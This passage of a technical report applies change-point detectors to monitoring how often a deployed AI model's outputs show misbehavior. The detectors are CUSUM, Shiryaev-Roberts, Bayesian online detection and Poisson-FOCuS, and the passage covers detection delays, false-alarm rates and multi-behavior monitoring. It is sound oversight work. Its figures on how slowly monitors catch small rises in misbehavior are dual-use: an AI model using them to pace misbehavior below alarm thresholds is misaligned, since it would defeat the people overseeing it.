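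The operator also has to choose which increase to design for. At a million outputs a day and one false alarm a year, a CUSUM designed for a doubling takes about 95 days to flag a 20% rise, not much longer than the 73 days for a CUSUM designed for a 20% rise. At one false alarm in ten years, the doubling design takes about 380 days and the other takes 174. After a 20% rise, the doubling design's statistic reaches the threshold only by chance, which is much less likely with the higher threshold needed for fewer false alarms.

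### Monitoring many behaviors at once

An operator will probably watch for more than one kind of misbehavior. Suppose it runs 1,000 detectors, one for each behavior, and each gives a false alarm every ten years on average. Together they produce an average of 100 false alarms a year, or about two a week. This average holds even if overlapping behaviors tend to set off several detectors at once, because average rates add up whether or not the detectors are independent.

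The obvious remedy is to make each detector's ARL 1,000 times longer, so that all the detectors together give one false alarm in ten years. This lengthens the delay in flagging a doubling by the time it takes to expect ln(1,000)/0.386, or about 18, events at the baseline rate. If each behavior has a baseline rate of one in a million and the service screens a million outputs a day, the delay rises from 15.6 days to 33.5. At a billion outputs a day, it rises from 48 minutes to 74. If the operator accepts one false alarm a year from the whole set, each detector needs an ARL of 1,000 years, and the delay at a million outputs a day is 27.5 days, compared with 9.8 days for a single behavior.

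A better way of combining the detectors could not improve on this by much. *Robustness of the N-CUSUM stopping rule in a Wiener disorder problem* considers N continuously varying signals and a rule that raises an alarm as soon as any one of N CUSUMs reaches its threshold. As false alarms become rare, the rule's delay exceeds the best possible by at most (2/μ²) ln N, where μ is the drift after the change. The information rate in that model is μ²/2, so the bound is ln N divided by the information rate. For 1,000 event streams and a doubling, the same formula gives the 18 expected baseline events above. The proof covers continuous signals, not event counts, but it suggests that a better rule could shorten the delay by at most 18 expected baseline events.

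Adding all the behaviors into one count helps only when they change together. At a million outputs a day, the combined count has an expected baseline of 1,000 events a day. If a faulty update doubled all 1,000 rates at once, a single CUSUM on that count would detect the change in about 40 minutes. If only one behavior's rate doubled, the combined rate would rise by 0.1%, and the combined count would gain about 0.0005 units of evidence a day, compared with 0.386 for a detector that watches that behavior alone. An operator can run the combined detector alongside the individual ones, since one more detector barely changes the total number of false alarms.

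The survey *Multi-stream Quickest Change Detection* (2026) notes that setting an ARL for each stream approximately controls the number of false alarms in a given period, but that an operator may care more about the proportion of alarms that are false. The expected value of this proportion is the false discovery rate. A hundred false alarms a year might be tolerable alongside 300 real changes, because three in four alarms would be correct, but if there were only five real changes, 95% of the alarms would be false and the people investigating them would probably stop taking them seriously.

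No detector can both keep the false discovery rate low at every moment and have a finite ARL, as *Multiple testing in multi-stream sequential change detection* (2025) explains. If nothing ever changes, a detector with a finite ARL will still raise an alarm eventually, and at that moment every change it has reported is false. A rule can avoid this by raising its threshold over time, but it may then be very slow to detect a late change, as *Multi-stream Quickest Change Detection* points out. This is a serious drawback when monitoring a deployed model, which may run for years before its behavior shifts.

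The proposed compromise, a criterion called error over patience, divides the error rate by the average time the operator has been monitoring. It allows more error the longer monitoring continues, much as an ARL does for a single stream. *Multiple testing in multi-stream sequential change detection* uses e-detectors to build procedures that meet this criterion, one for the false discovery rate and another for the expected number of false detections.

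## The Shiryaev-Roberts procedure on the same stream

At each moment, the Shiryaev-Roberts procedure takes the likelihood ratio for each time the change might have begun and adds them up, whereas CUSUM keeps only the largest. The reason to add them is that several starting times often fit the data almost equally well, and the largest ratio alone doesn't show how many there are. According to Polunchenko and Tartakovsky (2011), in *State-of-the-Art in Sequential Change-Point Detection*, Shiryaev proposed the procedure in 1961 for a continuously varying signal, and S. W. Roberts arrived at it independently in 1966 for a series of measurements.

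For data that arrive in daily batches, the two rules look very similar. Let Λ be the likelihood ratio for the latest day, which for a doubling is 2^N e^(−λ) if N events occurred and λ were expected. Write V for CUSUM's largest likelihood ratio and R for the Shiryaev-Roberts sum. Then

new V = max(1, V) × Λ

new R = (1 + R) × Λ

At each step, CUSUM keeps the larger of the old evidence and that of a fresh start, while Shiryaev-Roberts adds the two.

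### The rule for a doubled rate

An operator who logs the time of every event can update R continuously. We measure time in expected baseline events, as before. Between events, the likelihood ratio for each starting moment shrinks at a rate equal to its own size, so the whole sum shrinks at rate R. New starting moments join the sum all the time, each with a likelihood ratio of 1, and they add to it at rate 1. An event doubles every likelihood ratio. The rule is therefore

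between events: dR/dt = 1 − R

at each event: R doubles

and the alarm comes when R reaches a threshold A. During a quiet spell R drifts toward 1. After a gap of g, it has moved from its old value R to 1 + (R − 1)e^(−g).

The table applies this to the seven events used for CUSUM, starting from R = 0.

| Event | Gap before it | R just before | R just after |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.8 | 0.55 | 1.10 |
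| 2 | 0.3 | 1.08 | 2.15 |
| 3 | 1.9 | 1.17 | 2.34 |
| 4 | 0.4 | 1.90 | 3.80 |
| 5 | 0.1 | 3.54 | 7.07 |
| 6 | 0.5 | 4.68 | 9.36 |
| 7 | 0.2 | 7.85 | 15.70 |

The long gap before event 3 removes most of the evidence from the first two events, much as CUSUM's reset did, but some remains. Starting moments before event 1 still contribute 2.4 of the final Shiryaev-Roberts statistic of 15.7, and those in the gap before event 3 contribute 8.2. CUSUM ends at 2.27 on the logarithmic scale, which is a likelihood ratio of 9.6 for the single best starting moment, just before event 3.

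### An average run length without simulation

The CUSUM formula for the ARL took some work to derive. For Shiryaev-Roberts, a few lines are enough. Suppose the rate is still at baseline and consider a very short interval dt. An event occurs with probability dt and adds R to the statistic. The steady drift adds (1 − R)dt. The average change is

R dt + (1 − R)dt = dt

whatever the value of R. The statistic therefore grows on average exactly as fast as the clock, and R minus elapsed time averages zero. By the optional stopping theorem, this is still true at the moment of a false alarm, so the ARL equals the average value of R when the alarm sounds.

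Between events R moves toward 1, so it can pass a threshold A above 1 only at an event. R is below A just before that event, and the event doubles it, so R at the alarm is between A and 2A. The ARL is therefore also between A and 2A. An operator who screens a million outputs a day and sets A = 365 is guaranteed an average of at least a year between false alarms.

The guarantee holds even when outputs are dependent, as long as each likelihood ratio is correct given all earlier outputs. This condition is hard to meet when misbehavior is clustered.

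Accounting for the typical overshoot of the threshold A gives a more accurate estimate of the ARL. Du, Sokolov and Polunchenko (2014), in *An Exact Formula for the Average Run Length to False Alarm*, give the general approximation, in which the ARL is A divided by a constant between 0 and 1. For the doubling we calculate a constant of 0.794, so the ARL is about 1.26A. An ARL of 365 then needs a threshold of about 290, while setting A to 365, which guarantees an ARL of at least 365, gives an actual ARL of about 460. Raising A from 290 to 365 delays detection by only the time in which 0.6 baseline events are expected.

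When the procedure monitors for a fall in the rate, the statistic rises smoothly between events and drops at each one, so it reaches the threshold A without overshoot. Burnaev (2007), in *Quickest detection of intensity change for Poisson process in generalized Bayesian setting*, therefore sets A equal to the desired ARL.

### Shiryaev's posterior probability

R also has a Bayesian meaning. Take Shiryaev's prior, with a small constant chance ε of a doubling per expected baseline event. The operator can then calculate the posterior probability that the rate has doubled by now, given all the events so far. Bayraktar and Sezer, in *Quickest Detection for a Poisson Process with a Phase-type Change-time Distribution*, derive an equation for the odds of a change. With a baseline rate of 1 and a changed rate of 2, the odds double at each event, and dividing them by ε gives a statistic that follows

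dR/dt = 1 + εR − R

between events. As ε goes to zero, the middle term vanishes and the Shiryaev-Roberts rule remains. For small ε, the probability is

posterior probability of a change ≈ R / (R + 1/ε)

If doublings come about once per 1,000 expected baseline events, the 15.7 at the end of the table corresponds to a 1.5% probability that the rate has doubled, and the threshold of 290 corresponds to 22%. At that frequency, a detector with one false alarm a year can sound when a doubling probably hasn't happened. The operator can run the detector without knowing ε, but needs at least a guess at it to interpret an alarm.

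Shiryaev proved that, for a change point with this kind of prior, raising an alarm when the posterior probability of a change reaches a fixed level gives the smallest average delay among all rules with the same probability of a false alarm. When ε is tiny, the chance that the change arrives before the alarm is about ε times the ARL, so capping the probability of a false alarm sets a minimum ARL. *On Optimality Properties of the Shiryaev-Roberts Procedure* (Pollak and Tartakovsky, 2007) uses this small-ε limit to extend Shiryaev's result to a setting with no prior.

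### The Poisson disorder problem

Mathematicians call the Bayesian version for event streams the Poisson disorder problem, "disorder" being their word for the change. The usual aim is to minimize

probability of a false alarm + c × average delay

where c is the cost of one unit of delay relative to the cost of a false alarm. In our units, each unit of delay after a doubling allows one extra event, so c is roughly the harm of one extra event divided by the cost of a false alarm.

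A natural first guess at the threshold balances the extra delay from a short wait against the lower risk of a false alarm. If the posterior probability is π, waiting for a time dt adds cπ dt to the expected delay penalty and reduces the risk of a false alarm by ε(1 − π)dt, the chance that the change arrives in the meantime. The two are equal when π = ε/(ε + c). Galtčhuk and Razovskiĭ (1971) obtained this threshold in *The "disorder" problem for a Poisson process*.

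This threshold is the right one only if the posterior probability can't fall back below it after crossing it. Gapeev (2005), in *The Disorder Problem for Compound Poisson Processes with Exponential Jumps*, gives a condition for this that covers rate increases. For the doubling, ε + c must be at least 1, which means that one extra event has to be about as bad as a false alarm. This may hold for a behavior that could cause deaths. The condition fails for a milder behavior, where a false alarm is as bad as 50 extra events. The best threshold is then higher, because a quiet spell may soon bring the probability back down and spare the operator a false alarm. Gapeev credits Goran Peskir and Shiryaev with the complete solution for a Poisson process, which covers this case too.

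These solutions, like the theorems about CUSUM, assume that the rate after the change is known. Bayraktar, Dayanik and Karatzas (2006), in *Adaptive Poisson Disorder Problem*, give the new rate its own prior distribution, because a good alarm sounds before there are many events from which to estimate it. In general, the operator must then track infinitely many statistics, but if the new rate can take only k values, k statistics are enough. An operator who considered a doubling, a fivefold rise and a tenfold rise would need three. Bayraktar and colleagues fully solve one case, where the rate either rises or falls by the same known amount. The alarm in that case sounds when a pair of statistics crosses a curve, rather than when one statistic crosses a threshold.

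The prior for the timing can also be more general. Bayraktar and Sezer replace the constant chance of a change with a much broader family of distributions, which can approximate any distribution of the waiting time. This would suit an operator who expects trouble mainly a few weeks after each release. The best rule raises an alarm when a set of probabilities enters a region that Bayraktar and Sezer compute numerically.

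All of these results give the optimal rule for a prior and a delay penalty that the operator must supply. Without a record of past doublings, the operator has to guess ε, and when ε is small, the threshold ε/(ε + c) is roughly proportional to that guess.

### Changes that come after many false alarms

Like Lorden, Pollak and Tartakovsky judge detectors without a prior, but they suppose that the operator restarts the detector from zero after every false alarm and that the change comes only after many false alarms. The delay is the time from the change to the next alarm. In this setting, Shiryaev-Roberts has the smallest average delay among all rules with an ARL of at least a chosen value. They proved that this holds exactly for every ARL when observations come one at a time and are independent, and the operator knows both distributions. Ustinov (2009), in *A problem of the fastest detection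 of regime changing for Levy processes*, determined the optimal alarm time for a wide class of continuous-time processes that includes Poisson streams, using the closely related criterion obtained by letting ε go to zero.

A short calculation shows why a threshold on R is the right rule. A likelihood ratio converts an average at the baseline rate into an average under a change at a given moment. If we add up the delays for a change at every possible moment, the likelihood ratios add up to R, and the total delay becomes the baseline average of R accumulated over a whole run. Dividing by the ARL gives

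average delay for a late change = average height of R at baseline, up to the false alarm

This holds for any detector, including CUSUM, if the operator computes R alongside it. To keep the average height low without shortening the runs, a detector should end a run when R is high and let it continue when R is low.

For both detectors, Lorden's worst case is a change that arrives while the statistic is at zero. Pollak and Tartakovsky instead average over the statistic's possible values when the change arrives. Their setting suits systems where false alarms do little harm because a later check filters them out. They give the example of computer intrusion detection, where a second program checks each alarm against known attacks. An AI operator is in a similar position if an alarm only triggers an automatic second screening, but not if it takes a product offline.

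### How much the choice matters

Moustakides and colleagues compared the two detectors numerically under both criteria. They used normally distributed measurements with a standard deviation of 1, whose mean shifts from 0 to 0.01, 0.1, 0.5 or 1. The ARLs ranged from 50 to 10,000 measurements. They calculated the delays by solving equations, then checked several cases by simulation. The table gives their results for an ARL of 1,000. An early change is present from the start, and a late change follows many false alarms.

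| Shift in the mean | Early change, CUSUM | Early change, Shiryaev-Roberts | Late change, CUSUM | Late change, Shiryaev-Roberts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 819 | 955 | 683 | 485 |
| 0.1 | 243 | 299 | 206 | 194 |
| 0.5 | 30.6 | 34.1 | 28.0 | 27.4 |
| 1 | 10.3 | 11.1 | 9.8 | 9.6 |

Each detector does better on the criterion for which it is optimal. Shiryaev-Roberts has a 29% advantage for late changes at the smallest shift, but only about 2% at the two largest. CUSUM's advantage for early changes shrinks less, and Shiryaev-Roberts still takes 9% longer to detect them at a shift of 1.

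We made the same comparison for the one-in-a-million behavior that doubles, with an ARL of 365 expected baseline events.

| Detector | Threshold | Delay for an early change | Delay for a late change |
|---|---|---|---|
| CUSUM | 4.54 | 9.8 | 9.0 |
| Shiryaev-Roberts | 290 | 11.2 | 8.8 |

At a million screened outputs a day, Shiryaev-Roberts is about a day and a half slower if the rate has doubled from the start and about four hours faster if the doubling comes late. Measured in expected baseline events, these gaps stay almost the same when the ARL is longer, so at a billion outputs a day the first shrinks to two minutes and the second to 16 seconds.

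Starting R above zero removes the early disadvantage. Pollak proposed drawing the starting value at random, so that the average delay would be the same whenever the change came. Moustakides, Polunchenko and Tartakovsky (2009), in *A Numerical Approach to Performance Analysis of Quickest Change-Point Detection Procedures*, later used a fixed starting value, and in their examples a well-chosen one did at least as well as a random one. For the doubling, we estimate that starting R at 6.5 cuts the early delay from 11.2 to about 8.6 and shortens the average time to the first false alarm by only 6.5.

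When Polunchenko and Tartakovsky wrote their survey, nobody had found the rule that minimizes Pollak's worst-case measure in general. They report an exact solution for a stream whose event rate doubles, with the detector updated once per event. In that case a fixed head start is optimal and Pollak's random head start is not, but the proof covers only ARLs below about 2.2 events, which is far too short for any real monitor.

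For the running example, the choice between CUSUM and Shiryaev-Roberts hardly matters once monitoring is under way. CUSUM is the better default for a newly released model if both detectors start from zero. Shiryaev-Roberts is easier to set up because its threshold guarantees an ARL without further calculation.

The choice of detector matters more for small increases at low traffic. For small shifts, the detectors' relative speed depends almost entirely on the ARL multiplied by the information rate. In the results of Moustakides and colleagues, this product is 0.5 both for a shift of 0.1 with an ARL of 100 and for a shift of 0.01 with an ARL of 10,000. In both cases, Shiryaev-Roberts is 16% faster for late changes and 28% slower for early ones. The product is about 0.7 for a service that screens 100,000 outputs a day for a 20% rise, with one false alarm a year. The choice of detector could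 therefore shorten or lengthen the six-month delay calculated earlier by a month or more.

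## Bayesian online change-point detection on the same stream

CUSUM and Shiryaev-Roberts require the operator to supply the baseline rate and the size of the increase. Bayesian online change-point detection replaces both numbers with prior distributions and updates them as data arrive. *Bayesian Online Changepoint Detection* (Adams and MacKay, 2007) introduced the method under that name. *On-line Inference for Multiple Change Points Problems* (Fearnhead and Liu, 2007) presented an almost identical algorithm, developed independently.

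Both algorithms track the run length, the time since the last change. The run-length posterior assigns a probability to every possible time of the latest change and allows for any number of earlier ones, whereas Shiryaev's posterior is the probability that a single change of known size has happened.

### Updating the run length

The model divides the stream into runs, each with a constant event rate drawn independently from the same prior. For Poisson counts, a convenient prior is a gamma distribution with shape *a* and rate parameter *b*, which has mean *a*/*b* and standard deviation (√*a*)/*b*. We measure event rates per million screened outputs, so the baseline rate is 1. If a run has covered *T* million outputs and *N* events, the posterior for its event rate is a gamma distribution with shape *a* + *N* and rate parameter *b* + *T*. The prior is therefore equivalent to having already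 seen *a* events in *b* million outputs.

Averaging the Poisson formula over this gamma distribution gives a negative binomial distribution for the next count. With α = a + N, β = b + T and another million outputs to come,

P(next count = k) = [Γ(α + k) / (k! Γ(α))] × (β/(β + 1))^α × (1/(β + 1))^k

where Γ(n) is (n − 1)! for whole numbers. If traffic varies, the operator replaces every 1 in this formula with the number of outputs actually screened, in millions. *A Bayesian framework for change-point detection with uncertainty quantification* (2025) uses the same gamma updating for a known baseline that varies over time and an unknown multiple of it after the change.

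Each day's update has four steps:

1. For every possible run length, calculate the probability of the day's count from the formula above.
2. Multiply it by the current probability of that run length.
3. Assign a share 1 − H of the product to a run one day longer, and the remaining share H to a run length of zero. H is the hazard rate, the prior chance of a change per step.
4. Divide all the results by their total, so that they add up to 1, and add the day's events and outputs to each continuing run.

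Suppose an operator has screened a million outputs a day for 100 days, found 100 events, and is certain that the rate has not changed in that time. We use a hazard rate of 1% a day and a = b = 1, the prior that Adams and MacKay chose for weekly counts of coal-mine disasters. Over the next three days, the operator finds 1, 3 and 2 events.

| Day | Events | No change | Change after day 1 | Change after day 2 | Change after day 3 |
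|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 99.0% | 1.0% | | |
| 2 | 3 | 98.0% | 1.0% | 1.0% | |
| 3 | 2 | 97.2% | 1.2% | 0.7% | 1.0% |

On day 1 there is only one possible run length, so the count can't shift probability between run lengths, and 1% of the probability moves to a new run. On day 2 the probability of three events is 6.16% under the old run and 6.25% under the new run, whose prediction uses only the prior. These probabilities are nearly equal, so a day with three times the usual number of events provides almost no evidence of a change.

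By day 3, the event rate for the run that began after day 1 has a gamma distribution with shape 4 and rate parameter 2, so its mean is 2. The probability of two events is 21.9% under this run, compared with 18.7% under the old run and 12.5% under a run that began after day 2. The probability of a change after day 1 rises to 1.2%. If the operator had known that any change would double the event rate, the same counts would have raised that probability to 4.0%.

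### How the hazard rate and the prior affect detection

The hazard rate determines how much evidence it takes to make a change probable. Lowering it tenfold delays detection of a doubled event rate by about the time it takes to expect six events at the baseline rate, which is roughly the delay added by a tenfold longer ARL. The hazard rate is a probability per step, so an operator who switches from daily to hourly updates has to divide it by 24. Otherwise, the model's prior frequency of changes will be 24 times as high.

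The gamma prior matters most when nearly all counts are zero or one. Suppose a service screens 100,000 outputs a day, with 0.1 expected baseline events a day, and the operator sets a = b = 1 in events per day instead of events per million outputs. The prior then has a mean of one event a day, ten times the baseline. Two events in one day have a probability of 0.45% at baseline and 12.5% under this prior, so they multiply the odds of a new run by 28. At a hazard rate of 1%, a single such day raises the probability of a change just before it to 22%. At baseline, a day with two or more events occurs about once every 214 days. With the prior in events per million outputs, the same two events multiply the odds by only 1.7.

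A prior with a = b = 1 also puts 63% of its probability on rates below the baseline. A long quiet spell can therefore count as a change, whereas CUSUM and Shiryaev-Roberts ignore such spells when designed to detect increases. An operator who cares only about increases should either choose a prior that excludes decreases or check that the current run's rate is probably above the previous run's.

Vague priors slow detection because they spread probability over rates that never occur. The next table shows the effect at a million screened outputs a day. We assume that the baseline rate is known and that exactly two events occur each day after the change, and we consider only the run that began at the true change point. The evidence is the logarithm of the ratio of the data's probability under that run to its probability under the baseline.

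| Prior for the new rate, in multiples of baseline | Evidence after 10 days | Days to reach 5 units |
|---|---|---|
| Known to be 2 | 3.9 | 13 |
| Gamma, mean 2, standard deviation 0.7 | 3.2 | 15 |
| Gamma, mean 1, standard deviation 1 (a = b = 1) | 2.0 | 19 |
| Gamma, mean 100, standard deviation 100 | −0.6 | 26 |
| Uniform over all probabilities from 0 to 1 | −9.8 | 51 |

The uniform prior treats a rate of one in two as no less plausible than one in 500,000, so after ten days at the doubled rate, the evidence still favors no change by a factor of almost 20,000. A moderately wide prior weakens the evidence for a doubling much less, and it responds better to large increases. If the rate rises tenfold and ten events arrive in the first day, the prior with a = b = 1 gives 8.5 units of evidence, compared with 5.9 for a detector designed for a doubling.

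An operator could try to learn these settings from the data. In *On-line changepoint detection and parameter estimation with application to genomic data*, Caron, Doucet and Gottardo call having to know them in advance a severe limitation of Fearnhead and Liu's algorithm. They instead estimate the settings by maximum likelihood as observations arrive. This works for long genomic sequences with many changes, but a monitoring stream with one change or none so far provides very little data for estimating a hazard rate.

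### Choosing when to raise an alarm

Adams and MacKay wanted to predict the next observation, and their paper has no alarm rule. They plot the run-length posterior for the coal-mine data from 1851 to 1962 and mark the Coal Mines Regulations Act of 1887 on the same graph, but they don't report a detection delay or a false-alarm rate.

An alarm rule can't rely on the probability of run length zero, even though a run length of zero means a change has just happened. Step 3 always assigns a share H of the total to run length zero, so with a constant hazard rate its probability equals H every day, whatever the data. A workable rule has to use the probability that the current run began within some longer period, or the probability that the old run has ended.

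The ARL depends on the hazard rate as well as the threshold on that probability. Suppose the event rates before and after a doubling are known, and the alarm sounds when the probability of a doubling passes 50%. We calculate from the Shiryaev-Roberts formulas that the ARL is about 1,250 expected baseline events if the hazard rate is one in 1,000, and about 120 if it is one in 100.

The alarm threshold can also be derived from the costs of errors. *Sequential Bayesian Monitoring for Recoverable and Drifting Processes* (Ross, 2026) derives a rule for a single decision: raise an alarm when the probability of a change exceeds the cost of a false alarm divided by the combined cost of a false alarm and a miss. If a miss is ten times as costly as a false alarm, the threshold is 1/11, or 9%. *Risk-Calibrated Bayesian Streaming Intrusion Detection with SRE-Aligned Decisions* (2025) uses the same cost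 ratio for network intrusions, with a prior incident probability of 1%, and arrives at a threshold of 91%. It gets this figure by weighting the costs by the prior probabilities, but the posterior already includes the prior, so the prior is counted twice. An operator using this threshold would wait for far stronger evidence than the stated costs justify.

For continuous monitoring, Ross sets the alarm threshold by simulation rather than with the cost formula, because the best decision also depends on possible later observations. His test case is a series of exponential gaps between failures, with gamma priors on the rates and 50 earlier observations for learning the baseline. He simulated 1,000 sequences of 200 gaps without a change and looked for the threshold that gave an average of one false alarm per sequence. This led him to raise an alarm when the probability of being at baseline fell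 below 0.485. A different prior or hazard rate would need a new simulation.

When both rates are known, the operator can set the threshold without simulation. *Change Detection in Probability Flow ODE* (2026) writes the expected time to a false alarm as a function of the current posterior probability. This function satisfies a linear equation, and the paper solves for the threshold that gives the desired ARL. The full run-length posterior has too many components for this to be practical, so operators usually simulate instead. The package *gridcp* (2026) also calibrates its non-Bayesian detectors for Poisson counts by simulating data at the estimated background rate.

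If the baseline rate is known, the operator can also guarantee an ARL without knowing the new rate. For each possible starting moment of the change, the operator averages the likelihood ratio over the gamma prior, then adds the averages as in the Shiryaev-Roberts procedure. As with that procedure, a threshold of A gives an ARL of at least A. The method needs no hazard rate, and the prior affects the delay but not the guarantee.

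### The restarted detector for yes-or-no data

Researchers seldom analyzed the false-alarm rate or delay of Bayesian online detectors before 2020, according to *Distributed Consensus Algorithm for Decision-Making in Multi-agent Multi-armed Bandit* (2023). The analysis is difficult because the weight the algorithm gives each new run is a sum of the probabilities of every way to divide the past into runs, and the number of ways doubles with each observation.

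Alami, Maillard and Féraud (2020), in *Restarted Bayesian Online Change-point Detector achieves Optimal Detection Delay*, simplified this weight by treating all the data since the last restart as one run. Their detector takes yes-or-no observations, such as whether an output shows the behavior. It predicts the next one with Laplace's rule, (events + 1)/(outputs + 2), which is equivalent to a uniform prior on the probability. For each possible change point since the last restart, it checks whether

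η × P(data before the change point) × P(data after it) > P(all the data as one run)

If this is true for any of them, the detector raises an alarm and restarts. The parameter η replaces the hazard rate. Alami and colleagues shrink it roughly as 1/n, where n is the number of observations since the restart.

They prove two guarantees for independent observations. If the probability of an event stays constant and η is small enough, the chance of any false alarm before the change is at most δ. This is stricter than an ARL, because it covers the whole period before the change, however long that is. If η is also not too small and there are enough observations before the change, the detector finds the change within a stated delay with a probability of at least 1 − δ. When the period before the change is very long, Alami and colleagues show that this delay approaches

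ln(1/δ) / (2Δ²) observations

where Δ is the difference between the two probabilities.

The word "optimal" in the title refers to a lower bound on the delay, ln(1/δ) divided by the Kullback-Leibler divergence per observation. *Restarted Bayesian Online Change-point Detection for Non-Stationary Markov Decision Processes* (Alami, Mahfoud and Moulines, 2023), which extends the detector to observations with more than two categories, relates the guaranteed delay to this bound through Pinsker's inequality. Under that inequality the divergence is at least 2Δ², where Δ is the change in rate, so the guaranteed delay can be much longer than the lower bound. For common events the two are within a modest factor. For a rate that doubles from one in a million, Δ is one in a million. With δ = 5%, the guaranteed delay is then 1.5 trillion outputs, or about 4,100 years at a million outputs a day, while the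 lower bound is about eight days.

The detector's delay is far shorter than its guaranteed bound, but still long. For a typical doubling after 1,000 days at baseline, we calculated a delay of about 150 days at a million outputs a day, with η just small enough to meet the 5% false-alarm condition. Most of this delay comes from the uniform prior and the small η. The operator can make the uniform prior less unrealistic by grouping outputs into blocks of 100,000 and recording whether each block contains any events. The probability that a block contains an event is 9.5% before the change and 18.1% after it, and the delay falls to about 80 days. A CUSUM with a 5% risk of a false alarm over the same 1,000 days takes about 20 days, but the operator has to specify both rates. The comparison somewhat understates the restarted detector's performance, because its condition on η is cautious and its true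 false-alarm risk is probably well below 5%.

Published experiments don't cover events this rare. Alami and colleagues generated 2,500 yes-or-no sequences of 5,000 observations each, with the change after 10 to 1,000 observations and Δ between 0.01 and 1. The smallest Δ they tested is 10,000 times the one in our example. They report that the restarted detector compares favorably with the original Bayesian method. In a similar test on sequences of 2,500 observations, it outperformed a detector that compares the averages before and after each possible change point. Alami, Mahfoud and Moulines acknowledge that the method favors large changes in probability. *Online Heavy-tailed Change-point detection* (2023) reports that the restarted detector has a better delay bound on yes-or-no data than the paper's own method, but both bounds suit events that are fairly common.

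The restarted detector can still produce too many false alarms. *A Pragmatical Approach to Anomaly Detection Evaluation in Edge Cloud Systems* (2024) ran it 500 times on simulated measurements with one change at step 200 and found false alarms before and after that step. To control these false alarms, the study added a separate stopping rule with an adjustable weight.

### Repeated changes, dating and computing cost

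The Bayesian method suits an operator who has no reliable baseline at launch, because the current run's gamma distribution estimates both the rate and its uncertainty. After 100 events, the standard deviation is about 10% of the rate. But the old run's estimate also includes events that occur after the change, which raises the estimated rate and weakens the evidence for a change. With a = b = 1 and 100 days of history, we calculate that 19 days at the doubled rate give 3.9 units of evidence, compared with 5.1 when the baseline is known. Ross avoids this by estimating the baseline from an initial sample and then holding it fixed.

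The method can handle repeated changes without modification because every run can end. But Adams and MacKay's model treats a return to normal as another unknown rate, so after engineers fix a fault, the detector has to learn the old baseline again. Ross's version includes a recurring baseline state. He simulated batches of 500 items with a defect rate of 1%, which rose to 1.5% after batch 50, returned to 1% after batch 100 and rose to 2% after batch 150. With an uncalibrated threshold of 50%, the detector flagged the first increase after 11 batches, the return to baseline after 15 and the second increase after 3. Each batch has five expected baseline events, so the delay was 55 expected baseline events for the first increase and 15 for the second. These figures come from a single simulated sequence.

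The run-length posterior also gives a probability for each day on which the change could have happened, whereas CUSUM gives a single estimate of the date. Fearnhead and Liu extend this to the whole history of changes. They store the posterior from every step and draw a time for the latest change from the current posterior. They then draw the change before it from the posterior stored for that time, and continue back to the start. An operator who repeats this sampling many times can count how often the latest change falls just after a particular model update.

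The algorithm must store one more run length at every step, so total computation grows with the square of the number of steps. This is trivial for daily updates, which add only 365 run lengths a year. At a billion outputs a day, where CUSUM detects a doubling in 40 minutes, the operator would want to update every minute and would have about 526,000 run lengths after a year. Monitoring 1,000 behaviors would then take about half a billion calculations a minute.

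Adams and MacKay limit computation by dropping run lengths in the tail of the distribution once their combined probability is below a cutoff such as one in 10,000. *Thompson Sampling in Switching Environments with Bayesian Online Change Point Detection* (2013) describes the technique as dropping any run length with a small probability, which can miss changes when they are rare. If the operator expects a change every 1,000 days and updates every minute, each new run starts with a probability of about one in 1.4 million. Applied to individual run lengths, a cutoff of one in 10,000 would delete each new run before later data could raise its probability, so the detector would never find a change.

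Fearnhead and Liu's pruning is safer. They keep every run length whose probability is above a cutoff and a random selection of the rest, and raise the probabilities of the selected ones to the cutoff so that each run length keeps its correct probability on average. Most new runs are still dropped, but a doubled rate lasts for many updates, and a run that starts a few minutes after the change fits the data almost as well as one that starts at the change.

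## Gamma-ray burst detection: increases of unknown size and gradual increases

Gamma-ray bursts are flashes of high-energy light that astronomers attribute to matter collapsing into black holes. Satellites find them by counting photons and looking for a sudden excess. Ward and colleagues designed their detector for HERMES, a group of small satellites. A photon reaches the instrument about every 500 microseconds even without a burst, while burst monitors record fewer than one burst a day on average. Bursts last from a fraction of a second to a few minutes and range from barely visible to bright, so nobody knows the size of the increase in advance. The background rate also drifts over minutes to days as the satellite turns and orbits.

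The satellites have very little computing power for this search. Each HERMES satellite weighs about six kilograms, and its burst-search computer uses 0.4 watts on average, according to Baroni in *HERMES Pathfinder and SpIRIT*. Sending data to Earth also uses energy, so false alarms waste power.

Detectors usually count photons in windows of several preset lengths and compare each count with the background. A burst that lasts 0.2 seconds can go undetected in a two-second window, and a faint ten-second burst may be visible only in a long one. BATSE, a monitor launched in 1991, tested three window lengths, the longest just over a second. The monitor on the Fermi satellite, launched in 2008, can apply more than 120 tests. In its first four years, 135 of the 953 bursts that triggered it did so on timescales that BATSE's software had not covered, mostly longer ones. Searching additional photon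 energies helped much less. *Gamma-ray burst detection with Poisson-FOCuS and other trigger algorithms* (Dilillo, Ward and colleagues, 2023) reports that at least 83 of Fermi's first 491 bursts needed the new timescales, while only one needed a new energy range.

### How Poisson-FOCuS searches every size at once

CUSUM tests for one size of increase and considers every possible starting time. Poisson-FOCuS considers every size as well. For each starting time, let a be the number of events since then and b the number expected at the baseline rate. The log-likelihood ratio for a rise to μ times baseline is

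a ln μ − b(μ − 1)

This is the same expression as before, with μ in place of the fixed r. Plotted against μ, it is a curve that equals zero at μ = 1. If a is larger than b, the curve peaks at μ = a/b, the increase that fits the data best, where its height is a ln(a/b) − (a − b). The CUSUM statistic for any μ is the height of the highest curve at that μ, or zero if every curve is negative there. An algorithm that stores the curves therefore runs CUSUM for every possible increase. Statisticians call this a generalized likelihood ratio search, because it replaces the unknown size with the best-fitting one.

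Storing a curve for every past moment would soon overwhelm a small computer, but most curves can never become the highest. Each update has four steps:

1. Add the new count to a and the newly expected count to b for every stored curve.
2. Store a new curve for the latest count if its ratio a/b is above 1 and above that of the most recent stored curve.
3. If no new curve qualifies, discard the most recent stored curve if its ratio has fallen below that of the curve before it, or below 1.
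4. Calculate the peak of each remaining curve, and raise an alarm if any peak exceeds the threshold h.

The next table follows the algorithm for a week, with one event expected each day. Only two starting times are ever worth storing.

| Day | Events | Found / expected since day 1 | Peak | Found / expected since day 4 | Peak |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 | 3 / 1 | 1.30 | | |
| 2 | 1 | 4 / 2 | 0.77 | | |
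| 3 | 0 | 4 / 3 | 0.15 | | |
| 4 | 4 | 8 / 4 | 1.55 | 4 / 1 | 2.55 |
| 5 | 1 | 9 / 5 | 1.29 | 5 / 2 | 1.58 |
| 6 | 0 | 9 / 6 | 0.65 | 5 / 3 | 0.55 |
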